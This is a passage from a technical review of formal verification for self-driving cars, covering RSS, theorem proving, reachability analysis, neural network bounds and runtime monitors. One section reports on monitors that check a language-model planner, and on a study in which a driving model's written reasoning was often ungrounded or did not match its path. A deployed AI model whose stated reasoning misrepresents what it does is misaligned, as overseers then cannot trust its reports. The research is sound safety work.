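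A correct formula can still give a wrong answer on a computer, because computers round numbers. Rizaldi cites the failure of a Patriot missile and the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket as results of numerical errors. His program therefore replaces each number with an interval that is sure to contain it. Suppose the required distance lies between 29.34 and 29.36 metres and the actual gap between 29.35 and 29.37. The intervals overlap, so the program cannot confirm that the gap is large enough and rejects it. The program may reject a safe distance, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

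The thesis also translates German overtaking rules into temporal logic. Terms such as "in the left lane" are defined using functions that Rizaldi proved correct, including one that computes which lanes a car occupies. A monitor uses these definitions to check whether a recorded or planned drive obeys the rules. The proofs guarantee that the monitor applies the formulas correctly, but not that the formulas match the law or that any car obeys them.

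Rizaldi assumes that sensor errors stay within known bounds and covers only the motion planner, which works out the car's path. A full proof would also have to cover the sensors, processors, operating system and controllers, and he calls this "a tall order to accomplish".

### Proofs about control and motion

André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed *differential dynamic logic* for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A short program in this logic describes a car approaching a wall:

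( ( a := −b ∪ ( ?enough-room ; a := A ) ) ; t := 0 ; { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε } )*

The symbol ∪ means that the controller may either brake at rate b or, if a test confirms that there is enough room, accelerate at rate A. The part in curly brackets then moves the car for up to ε seconds, without letting it reverse. The star repeats the whole program any number of times. Because the program doesn't fix which option the controller takes, one proof covers every controller that fits the pattern.

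The proof needs a statement that is true at the start, stays true through every repetition, and rules out a crash. Here it is that the car could still stop before the wall:

x + v²/(2b) ≤ wall

The left side is the position where the car would stop if it braked now. While the car brakes, this position changes at the rate v + (v/b)·(−b) = 0, so it stays fixed. This calculation holds for every speed. If the controller accelerates instead, the test must ensure that the statement will still hold ε seconds later.

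Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used this logic and the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove four safety properties for a robot that can steer and change speed:

| Property | Guarantee | Assumptions about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never hits a stationary obstacle | They do not move |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest if a collision happens | A maximum speed |
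| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves the obstacle room to avoid it | A maximum speed and reaction time, and a minimum braking power |
| Passive orientation safety | The robot avoids causing collisions at its front and sides | Whoever hits it from behind is responsible |

Passive safety assumes very little, since an obstacle may turn in any direction and even try to hit the robot. The price is distance. Suppose a robot travelling at speed v takes ε seconds to react, without accelerating, and then brakes at rate b. An obstacle with maximum speed V may approach it the whole time, so the robot needs a gap of

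v·ε + v²/(2b) + V·(ε + v/b)

Under this rule, a delivery robot that travels at 2 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared must stay 4.25 metres from a pedestrian who walks at up to 1.5 metres per second. A car with the same reaction time that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared must stay 140 metres from any vehicle that can go as fast, including one in the next lane, which makes driving in traffic impossible.

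Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's stopping distance to the gap the robot must keep. If the pedestrian takes one second to react and then slows down at 1.5 metres per second squared, she needs 2.25 metres to stop, and the required gap grows to 6.5 metres.

A robot that never moves satisfies all these properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their safe robot can reach a waypoint and get through an intersection. Their proofs allow for limited sensor errors and for brakes and motors that respond imprecisely. The speed and braking limits are symbols, so engineers can insert their own values without repeating the proof.

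Most proofs about cars in this logic have concerned straight roads. Rizaldi cites a proof by Loos and colleagues that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance. Strauss and Mitsch used the logic for their proof about two cars in one lane and to study whether the RSS limits are optimal as well as safe.

### Building a proof from parts

RSS describes how to avoid a crash but not how to get anywhere, and each new traffic situation needs its own rule and its own proof. Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, address both problems. Their logic extends Floyd–Hoare logic, which computer scientists use to prove programs correct. Its statements have the form

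{A} α {B} : S

If A is true when the car starts manoeuvre α, the car completes it, B is true at the end, and the safety condition S holds throughout. A is a condition the car can check now, and B can be a goal such as "stopped at the emergency bay".

The group's main example is a car that must cross one or more lanes, keeping safe distances from the other vehicles, and stop at a set place on the hard shoulder. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* explains that the proof works backwards from the goal, so the starting condition of each manoeuvre becomes the goal of the one before it.

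In an illustrative example of one step of this proof, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second in the lane beside an empty shoulder. A van ahead of it in the same lane is travelling at a steady 15 metres per second.

1. *Braking on the shoulder.* At 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 20²/8 = 50 metres to stop. This manoeuvre therefore reaches the goal if the car is on the shoulder at least 50 metres before the stopping place. If it has more room, it brakes later.
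2. *Moving onto the shoulder.* The lane change takes four seconds, during which the car covers 80 metres. To have 50 metres left afterwards, it must start at least 130 metres before the stopping place.
3. *Keeping a safe distance.* With the parameters of the first worked example, RSS requires 40.3 metres between these two vehicles. The gap shrinks by 20 metres during the lane change, so it must be at least 60.3 metres at the start.

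The rule for joining the two manoeuvres is

from {A} α {B} : S and {B} β {C} : S, conclude {A} α ; β {C} : S

Here α is the lane change and β is the braking. A requires 130 metres to the stopping place and 60.3 metres to the van, B requires the car to be on the shoulder with at least 50 metres left, and C is the goal. B has to be exactly the same in both proofs. If the first proof established only that the car ends up on the shoulder, the car might have 30 metres left, and the second proof would not apply. To add an earlier lane change, the engineers need only prove that it ends with A true.

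The result depends on the van holding a steady speed. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, extend the logic to cases where such an assumption fails. If another vehicle changes speed, the car abandons the manoeuvre and follows ordinary RSS. They prove a strong guarantee, that the car stops at the right place without a collision if the other vehicles hold their speed, and a weak one, that it still avoids a collision if they don't. Since traffic rarely holds a constant speed for long, often only the weak guarantee will apply.

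Junctions are harder to verify because each vehicle may go first or wait, so the cases multiply. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which engineers describe each vehicle separately, and a program combines the descriptions and works out when the ego vehicle's response is safe. In the case study, the ego vehicle turns across the path of one oncoming car.

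Haydon and colleagues also give a reason for doing this work separately for each situation. In another team's tests, the autopilot of the CARLA driving simulator behaved dangerously at an intersection even though an RSS-based software library was guarding it. The library had essentially applied the rule for following a car in a single lane.

### Model checking lanes and junctions

Model checkers need less human guidance than theorem provers, but they need a simpler model of the road. *Multi-lane spatial logic* provides one by leaving out most of the physics. Each car reserves the stretch of lane it needs, including its braking distance. Before changing lanes, it claims a stretch of the next lane, much as a driver uses a turn signal. The cars are safe as long as no two reservations overlap.

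*Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018) uses UPPAAL to check a lane-change controller built on this logic. The researchers confirmed that the controller was safe but found that it could fail to make progress. For instance, two cars on either side of a gap might both claim it, both withdraw, and repeat this forever. The researchers changed the controller to prevent such behaviour. The logic had also been adapted from motorways to city traffic, and *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) extends that urban version to the traffic rules for junctions.

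These models can leave out how a car brakes because they assume that something else keeps it inside its reservation. A model of RSS has to include braking, since the RSS rules are about acceleration and braking. In 2018, Roohi and colleagues asked whether any automatic tool could handle those rules.

### What the 2018 benchmark found

Roohi and colleagues restated the basic RSS rules for any finite number of cars on a straight road, precisely enough to enter into a theorem prover. They then posed five problems. Two concern whether the rules prevent collisions, with exact measurements and with small errors. Two concern whether cars can follow the rules at all, with and without small deviations. The last is whether every crash has a responsible party.

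Writing the rules out exposed several faults in the 2017 version of RSS:

- The rules restricted the rear car at the blame time itself, when the situation is still safe by definition and no car can know that it is about to change.
- The blame time had no value if a situation was safe up to some moment and dangerous from that moment on.
- The following distance could shrink to almost nothing, although the sideways distance always included a small margin.
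- The paper stated that a car can't keep its sideways speed at exactly zero, but a parked car does.
- A rear car that had stopped in a dangerous situation could never move forward again, and a front car that had stopped could never again slow down.

The last objection seems too strong for RSS as Mobileye later described it, because a stopped car may move off once the distance is safe. The correction by Roohi and colleagues also has a fault. It requires the rear car to keep decelerating by at least b_min while the danger lasts, but doesn't let cars reverse. If the car has stopped 20 centimetres behind another stationary car, the distance still counts as dangerous, so the car must slow down further from a speed of zero, which is impossible without reversing. Experts introduced this conflict while correcting a short set of rules, which supports checking such rules by machine.

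No automatic tool could do so at the time. Roohi and colleagues examined nine tools and found that none could even express the problems. They examined one tool in two versions, so the counts below are out of ten.

| Feature | Why the problems need it | Tools without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear motion | Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed | 5 |
| Ranges of acceleration | RSS limits acceleration but does not fix its value | 6 |
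| Delays | Cars act on information that is slightly out of date | 10 |
| Unlimited positions and speeds | The model sets no end to the road | 5 |
| Unlimited time | The guarantee must hold for the whole drive | 4 |
| Robustness | Measurements contain small errors | 10 |

### Newer tools

Papers from 2026 describe three tools that handle more vehicles or run much faster, but none of them solves the five problems.

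*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) divides the road into a grid of cells. Its logic adds "front", "back", "left" and "right" to the usual temporal operators and can refer to vehicles by name. For example, the formula □ @SV ¬POV means that the other vehicle (POV) is never in the same cell as the ego vehicle (SV).

Even a small grid allows a huge number of histories. Two cars on a grid of 15 cells can occupy 15² = 225 combinations of cells, which gives 225⁵, or about 577 billion, histories over five moments. If each car can only stay put or move one cell forward, at most 225 × 4⁴ = 57,600 remain. The fastest of the paper's three algorithms uses such limits on movement, and it handled larger following and platooning problems than the simplest one could finish in ten minutes.

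It offers no advantage without such limits. On a grid of just four cells, with two cars and hazards that could appear anywhere, all three algorithms had to examine 16,843,008 histories of up to three moments. The logic also doesn't model braking distances, since a car moves from cell to cell. Tulcan and colleagues recommend the method for work done in advance, such as generating test cases.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vehicles' motion continuous. Engineers using the tool, which first appeared in 2023, write each vehicle's decision rules in Python and supply a map and a description of the sensors. The tool follows the set of possible states forward in time, branches wherever a vehicle might change its manoeuvre, and checks the safety conditions in every branch. It verified a scenario with seven cars in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop. In another test, three cars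 that were safe on straight lanes could come too close on curved ones with the same decision rules.

Verse is fast partly because it describes each vehicle's possible states as a simple box, which loses precision as vehicles are added. Li and colleagues tested a line of braking vehicles in which the true smallest gap was about 12 metres. Verse guaranteed a gap of at least 11.1 metres for two vehicles, 7.7 for three and 4.3 for four. Another tool, JuliaReach, guaranteed about 11.9 metres every time but took 21 to 42 times as long. If Verse's figure kept falling at the same rate, a fifth vehicle would bring it to about 0.8 metres, below the one metre the test requires, and Verse would report a possible violation where there is none.

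Verse handles limited sensor noise, one of the features missing in 2018. In one example it allows for errors of half a metre in the perceived positions of other cars. However, vehicles can influence one another only when one changes its manoeuvre, so Verse can't represent a cruise control that constantly adjusts to the gap ahead. In the experiments with cars, the program used simulations or a trained neural network to estimate how far similar trajectories can spread apart, so those results are only as reliable as the estimates.

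*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a car will stay at least two seconds from a collision. In its example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 5 metres per second towards the end of its lane, where it can go into a left or a right lane. Each of these lanes has a car 5.5 metres ahead. The left car is also travelling at 5 metres per second, so the gap stays constant and the program accepts that lane. The right car is travelling at 2 metres per second, so the ego vehicle would reach it in 5.5/3, or about 1.8 seconds, and the program rejects that lane.

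In tests with up to 50 surrounding vehicles, a check took at most about 61 millionths of a second. But the program assumes every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration. If the car on the left braked at 8 metres per second squared, it would stop within 1.6 metres, and the ego vehicle would reach it in about 1.4 seconds. The lane the program accepted would then break the two-second rule as well. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that their verdicts hold only if this forecast is correct, and they have not yet produced a machine-checked proof that the calculations are sound.

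### Checking each plan while the car drives

Reachability analysis can replace a single forecast with the reachable set of every other vehicle. A plan is safe if it keeps the ego vehicle clear of all these sets. Althoff and Dolan (2014) applied this method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*. Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that nobody could verify every traffic situation in advance, so the car does the calculation as it drives.

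Because the sets keep growing, the car can only check a short piece of its plan and a fallback manoeuvre that would then bring it to a safe stop. In a one-dimensional example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a van travelling at 15. The van may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at up to 3, but it may not reverse. The plan is to hold the ego vehicle's speed for another half second, and the fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared after that.

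| Time (seconds) | Front of the ego vehicle (metres) | Possible positions of the van's rear (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.5 to 37.9 |
| 1 | 19.3 | 41 to 46.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 44.1 to 66 |
| 3 | 41.3 | 44.1 to 88.5 |
| 3.8 | 43.3 | 44.1 to 109.5 |

By the time the ego vehicle stops, the van could be anywhere in a 65-metre stretch. Only the near end of that stretch matters, and the ego vehicle stops about 70 centimetres short of it, so the program accepts the plan.

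Half a second later, the van has held its speed and the gap is 27.5 metres. The planner again proposes holding 20 metres per second for half a second. That now requires a gap of at least 29.3 metres, so the program rejects the plan and the car brakes, following the fallback that the program has already checked. The car therefore always has a verified manoeuvre available, even if the planner proposes an unsafe plan or the calculation of a new fallback fails. As with RSS, the proof proceeds step by step, with each accepted plan leaving the car a safe way to stop.

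On a real road, the reachable sets are areas, and assuming that others drive lawfully makes them smaller. Rizaldi's thesis includes a proof in Isabelle that one method of predicting these areas is correct, including its rounding, so a theorem prover can support reachability analysis too.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, the 2020 paper that defined legal safety, added the method as a separate layer on top of an existing planner. The researchers tested it in simulations of critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored other road users. According to the university's announcement (TUM, 2020), the layer prevented accidents without making the car drive worse and brought it to a safe stop in emergencies.

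The test with the oblivious planner is strong evidence that the car's safety doesn't depend on the planner. It is weaker evidence about driving in traffic, because recorded road users can't react when the simulated car brakes. The claim that performance didn't suffer is also hard to reconcile with Heydecker's expectation of slow, stop-and-go driving around pedestrians. Only trials on busy streets could settle that question. Later projects have added formal traffic rules to the check, and *SanDRA* applies the check to a planner that uses a language model.

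### When every car follows the same protocol

The guarantees so far concern safety, and a car can often stay safe by waiting. To prove that every car also makes progress, researchers have to assume more about the other cars. An *assume-guarantee* proof makes these assumptions explicit. Each car is guaranteed to behave in a certain way, provided that the others meet their own guarantees.

Richard Murray's group at Caltech designed a protocol of this kind for traffic consisting entirely of self-driving cars. Each car always keeps enough room to brake as a last resort. When several cars need the same space, the protocol determines which goes first, based partly on how long each has waited. The group proved that cars following the protocol never collide, and that all of them reach their destinations if traffic is sparse enough.

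A simplified version shows why priority has to depend on waiting time. Suppose four cars reach a crossing together, and a fixed list decides which goes first. If new cars ranked at the top keep arriving, the car at the bottom may wait forever. If instead the car that has waited the most turns goes first and the list only breaks ties, each of the original four waits for at most three others.

If one car ignores the protocol, progress is the first guarantee to fail. A car that breaks down in the middle of the crossing makes everybody behind it wait, and a car that falsely reports a long wait can keep going first. Neither has to cause a collision, so proving safety alone would not reveal either problem.

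The ego vehicle is safe only against misbehaviour that its last-resort braking allows for. Suppose the ego vehicle has its turn and is 2 metres from the point where the paths cross, travelling at 5 metres per second, when another car drives in out of turn. Even if the ego vehicle brakes at once at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it will enter the other car's path. It relied on the other car's promise to wait, just as a car with a proof of legal safety relies on others to stop at red lights.

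Passive safety would still hold here, because it assumes only that the other car has a maximum speed. But with a reaction time of half a second, the formula above would require the ego vehicle to stay 12.5 metres away from every car that could move at 5 metres per second, so it would never get a turn at a busy crossing.

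## Verifying and guarding learned driving policies

Most of the proofs so far concern controllers with hand-written rules. Many newer driving policies are neural networks trained on examples of driving. An *end-to-end* network learns the whole step from camera images to a steering angle or a path, without an intermediate list of lanes and vehicles.

### Why camera images resist proof

The rule □(pedestrian-ahead → slow-down) requires a car to slow down whenever a pedestrian is ahead. In a hand-coded controller, "pedestrian-ahead" is a variable, so a program can check what happens when it is true. An end-to-end network has no such variable. Its input is a grid of brightness values, and nobody can write down which grids show a pedestrian, who might be a child in a raincoat behind a parked bus. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) add in *Drive the Thoughts* that the internals of these networks do not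 correspond to the terms of driving specifications, such as lanes and right of way.

Checking every image is also impossible. A colour image of only 84 by 28 pixels consists of 7,056 numbers. If each has 256 possible values, the number of different images has almost 17,000 digits.

The network itself is hard to analyse exactly. A common type is built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged (active) and replace a negative one with zero (inactive). For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear formula, but a network with 5,152 units can have up to 2⁵¹⁵² patterns. Networks that receive positions and speeds instead of images usually have only a few layers and are fairly easy to verify, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026). Few studies have handled camera images directly.

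### Bounding a network's output

*Bound propagation* pushes a whole range of inputs through a network at once and calculates a range that the output cannot leave. Consider a toy network whose input s is the strength of fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (dense), and whose output is the resulting change in steering:

h₁ = max(0, 2s − 1)

h₂ = max(0, s)

change in steering = h₁ − h₂

A tester who tries only clear air and dense fog sees zero change both times and finds nothing wrong. But with the fog at half strength, the change is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

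Bound propagation catches this. Over the whole range of s, both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the change lies between −1 and 1. This is correct but too wide, because it allows for h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, which no value of s produces. Cutting the range into equal pieces and taking the worst result gives tighter bounds:

| Pieces | Lowest possible change | Highest possible change |
|---|---|---|
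| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 16 | −0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| True range | −0.5 | 0 |

If the car can tolerate a change of 0.6 either way, sixteen pieces are enough to prove the network safe. A method called CROWN carries formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Here h₁ is never more than s, and h₂ equals s, so the change is at most s − s = 0. The calculated range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, so passing the check proves the network safe, but a safe network may still fail it.

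Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied CROWN to small networks that use one front camera to steer a simulated car at a constant 20 miles an hour. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban main road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The largest network had 101,888 units.

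They first tried a standard formula to define fog in pixels. Its images resembled the simulator's fog fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's images. They therefore captured a clear and a foggy image from the same spot and used s to blend one into the other, and did the same for night and low sun. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

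The car has 67 centimetres of free lane on each side. At this speed, a constant steering error of about 0.84 degrees would carry it across that space in 1.85 seconds, a time the researchers had fitted to the highway drives. A network passed if bad visibility could not shift its steering by more than this angle on average over a lap, even if the strength of the visibility problem changed from place to place. The calculation for the urban road covered 133 places and took a few minutes. Driving every combination of ten strengths at each place would take 10¹³³ laps.

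Clear conditions are the baseline, so a pass there is trivial. Of the other twelve combinations of network, road and condition, five passed and seven failed. The simulated car stayed in its lane in all five that passed and left its lane in five of the seven that failed. In the other two failures, it drove safely because no fixed strength of the condition broke the limit, but the researchers found patterns of changing strength that did.

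On the urban road, the network that had learned only from clear conditions had an average steering error of 69 per cent of the limit in full fog, but 101 per cent in fog at 41 per cent strength. With low sun, the error was 37 per cent of the limit at full strength and 187 per cent at 60 per cent strength. The network would have passed in both conditions if it had been checked only at full strength, and Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay between the test cases.

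That conclusion doesn't explain why the simulated car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Those laps used full strength, where the calculated error was well within the limit, so intermediate strengths can't be the cause. The averaging may be the reason, because a car that drifts too far left on one stretch and too far right on another leaves its lane twice but has an average error near zero. The proof bounds average steering under blends of simulated images, and a network can meet that bound without keeping the car in its lane.

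### Putting a monitor around the network

Other researchers leave the network unverified and add a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that checks each plan and can trigger a safe fallback. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical end-to-end systems will need something similar, because formal verification of such networks is far less developed than benchmark testing.

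In *SanDRA*, the unproved part is a language model that receives a text description of the scene and returns three ranked manoeuvres. Each combines a speed action (accelerate, keep speed, slow down or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right). The monitor translates each manoeuvre into a temporal-logic formula and computes the ego vehicle's reachable set, leaving out every state that violates the formula or touches an area another vehicle may occupy. If the set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, the monitor rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car follows a fallback plan to a safe state.

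The computed set is slightly too large because the method treats the car as a moving point. An empty set therefore proves that the manoeuvre has no safe version, but a non-empty set does not strictly prove that one exists. The guarantee comes from the fallback plan, which the program calculates in parallel.

In one example, the car was approaching an intersection at 7.7 metres per second with the instruction "drive faster". The model, GPT-4o, suggested three manoeuvres, in this order: accelerating into the right-hand lane, moving into that lane at constant speed, and slowing down in its own lane. The monitor rejected the first two and accepted the third. When the researchers added three German traffic rules, the monitor rejected the third as well, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another of the rules forbids without good reason.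 The fallback plan dealt with this rule conflict by stopping the car.

The researchers also ran the system in a highway simulator and compared it with DiLu, a language-model planner without such a monitor. These are the results of 30 short runs in dense four-lane traffic:

| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance (metres) | Time in fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | 95 | – |
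| Monitor with one forecast per vehicle | 73% | 94 | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97% | 68 | 25% |
| Monitor with reachable sets of other vehicles | 100% | 89 | 7% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 70 | 27% |

Replacing a single forecast with reachable sets eliminated the collisions and only slightly reduced the distance the car travelled. Adding the traffic rules reduced it much more, partly because most runs began with the car already too close to the one ahead. Even with the rules added, the car satisfied all three and avoided a collision in only about 21 of 30 time steps.

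GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds on average to answer, during which the car in the example would travel 43 metres. A small model running locally took 0.67 seconds, and the monitor's check took 0.03 seconds. Checking all twelve combinations of actions was faster than waiting for either language model. The language model therefore adds nothing to the car's safety and only provides a preference among manoeuvres.

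### When the monitor's picture is wrong

*SanDRA* takes the detected obstacles as given, so its guarantee, like the earlier ones, assumes accurate sensing. If the cameras miss a van, the language model can't plan around it, and the monitor may approve a plan that drives into it.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS and similar methods work on distances and speeds, and are not designed to detect when a network reports a nonexistent object or misinterprets a direction.

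Some monitors get their information about the scene from the network they supervise. The one in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) compares each driving command with explicit safety rules and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. It raised task success by 15 per cent without retraining. But it works only with models that expose their signals about the scene, and it can't account for a pedestrian missing from those signals.

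Giving the monitor its own sensors would help it catch pedestrians the network misses. If the network and the monitor each missed one pedestrian in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in a million. But fog and darkness affect both at once, so the real rate would be higher, and their individual error rates aren't enough to calculate how much higher.

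### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is an automated search for a counterexample to a specification. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) distinguish it in *D4+* from ordinary testing, in which engineers choose which situations to check. In falsification, an optimisation program uses the result of each simulation to choose the next one.

The program needs a score that measures how close each run comes to violating the specification. For the specification "the gap is always more than 2 metres", the score can be the smallest gap during the run minus 2, so a negative score means a violation. Suppose a car cuts in 30 metres ahead and the smallest gap is 9 metres, which gives a score of 7. When the car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the score drops to 2. The program therefore tries 15 metres. The gap shrinks to 1.5 metres and the score is −0.5, so this run is a counterexample.

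A model checker can also choose which situations to simulate. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (December 2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta used one to try to prove that a certain traffic situation could never occur. The checker produced a counterexample, a sequence of events leading to that situation, which a program converted into a scenario for the CARLA driving simulator.

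Each situation places two other cars in the eight cells around the ego vehicle at two successive moments, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possibilities. The researchers selected 144 and ran each in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, for 1,728 runs per policy. They tested four learned policies that other teams had published:

| Policy | Runs that hit a vehicle in front | Runs that missed the goal | Runs that matched the planned situation |
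|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 |
| TF++ | 228 | 230 | 610 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 |

TCP rarely crashed because it stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane, but this also kept it from making progress. In one rainy night scenario, Interfuser kept accelerating while a car moved into its lane, and it braked only after the crash. The same situation caused no crash in the other three weather conditions.

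Only 27 per cent of the runs matched the situation the model checker had planned, mainly because vehicles moved differently in the simulator than in the model. The actual coverage was therefore much patchier than the systematic coverage planned.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, focused on the moment when a car must switch from waiting to going, such as when joining a main road. They tested four open autopilots (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL), using only starting positions that allowed a safe course of action. The simulator gave each autopilot a ready-made description of the scene, so camera errors can't explain the results.

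The 14,506 autopilot tests revealed 3,962 defects (27 per cent), including accidents, traffic violations and software failures. Crossings with a yield sign had the highest rate, with defects in half the tests. Autoware passed all 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. The defect rates come from deliberately difficult situations, so they don't show how often the autopilots would fail in ordinary traffic. Some vehicle behaviour was also unrealistic, since the LGSVL autopilot could stop from 20 metres per second within 5 metres.

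A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. If a policy had completed all 1,728 runs without a crash, and the runs had been a random sample of traffic, its true crash rate could still have been about one in 580. Li and colleagues hoped to learn more from each test by choosing the hardest cases, since a car that handles those should also handle easier ones. But in some lane-change tests, Apollo waited safely at certain distances from the other vehicles and got into trouble at shorter ones, where it had even more reason to wait.

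### Written reasoning as a specification

Some recent driving models produce a sentence of reasoning along with each path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead". The sentence contains terms that the pixels lack, so it might serve as a specification for the path. Yu and colleagues tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open 10-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA.

They collected 150 pairs of reasoning and path from simulations based on real drives. Without looking at the path, they judged whether each piece of reasoning met three criteria:

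- *Grounding*: the images support every fact that the reasoning relies on.
- *Safety*: the proposed manoeuvre is safe in the actual scene.
- *Coherence*: the facts plausibly justify the manoeuvre.

All three held in 100 of the 150 cases. Of the 50 failures, 43 involved grounding, 7 an unsafe manoeuvre and 6 incoherence, with some cases failing in two ways. In one failure, the model kept its distance from a "lead vehicle" that was really in the next lane. The reasoning was fairly reliable for following another car (40 of 52) and keeping to the lane (61 of 75), but poor for changing lanes (16 of 42) and yielding (3 of 8).

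One researcher labelled most of the cases alone. A second researcher independently labelled ten and agreed on nine. The sample favours variety over typical driving, and NVIDIA has since released a newer model, so the one-in-three failure rate applies only to this collection.

In 26 of the 100 reliable cases, the path did not match the manoeuvre stated in the reasoning. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign. The best automatic monitor gave a language model the path's position relative to the lane, because following a bend can otherwise look like changing lanes. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms. A monitor also needs to be fast, since the car makes a new plan every tenth of a second. One judge was nearly fast enough but raised 22 false alarms, and a more accurate one took almost four seconds.

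These monitors also had an advantage they would lack on the road, because people had already removed the unreliable reasoning. Without that step, the model under test produces the specification it is checked against. If its reasoning includes the false claim that the next lane is empty and the car then moves into that lane, the path still matches the reasoning.

### What companies use

Ghalan and colleagues describe the usual practice as a cycle of testing and patching. Companies compile the results into a *safety case*, a written argument that the car is safe enough. Their examples are Waymo documents from 2020 and 2023, which are weak evidence of Waymo's methods in 2026. Mobileye says its robotaxis have a separate runtime monitor.

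Yu and colleagues report that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model in the same family, with a reward for agreement between its written reasoning and its path. This reward encourages the model to follow its reasoning, but it doesn't check individual plans while the car is driving.

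## From pass or fail to degrees of violation

In one test, the *SanDRA* monitor rejected all three manoeuvres, so accelerating into the next lane got the same verdict as slowing down in the car's own lane, although slowing down was the milder choice. A binary specification can't express that difference. Some researchers therefore write specifications that measure how badly a plan breaks each rule and rank the rules by importance.

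### Where two verdicts are too few

The argument against binary specifications has three premises:

1. In some reachable situations, every available action breaks a rule.
2. A binary specification gives all of those actions the same verdict.
3. The car must still choose one of them.

In such a situation, the specification gives the car no guidance, even though its choice may decide whether someone gets hurt.

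Rule conflicts like the one between the two Singapore handbooks can leave a car with no permitted action. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Austin, Texas, in which a scooter rider fell from a bike lane into the path of a Waymo. The car swerved into the lane on its left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. It could not both avoid the rider and stay in its lane, and it had to choose, because even holding its course was a choice. If a specification joins "hit nobody" and "stay in lane" with "and", hitting the rider and swerving around them both violate it.

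The argument doesn't show how often these conflicts occur or how serious they are. Many are trivial, such as having to put a wheel over a solid line on an empty road.

Adding exceptions to the rules would fix some of these cases. If the lane rule doesn't apply when leaving the lane avoids a collision, then swerving satisfies the specification and hitting the rider violates it. In principle, exceptions could handle every case, since an engineer could find the best action in each situation and permit only that one. But the engineer would have to rank the actions first, and the exceptions would only record that ranking case by case. A single list of the rules in order of importance covers every combination of them. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) calls the case-by-case approach "cumbersome and often intractable".

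An exception also switches a rule off completely. Once the exception applies, crossing the line by 20 centimetres and crossing it by two metres are equally acceptable. The engineer can add "no further than necessary", but a program has to measure how far the car crosses to apply that condition.

RSS is binary, but under its own assumptions its rules don't contradict each other, so the argument applies only to binary specifications that try to cover as much as a traffic code does. *Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) points out that RSS offers no way to resolve conflicts among traffic laws. Mobileye already ranks one rule above another when it lets a car break lane rules during an evasive manoeuvre.

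RSS also gives little guidance once a crash is unavoidable. A rear car complies whether it brakes at exactly b_min or twice as hard, although it would hit the car ahead much more gently if it braked harder.

### Rulebooks

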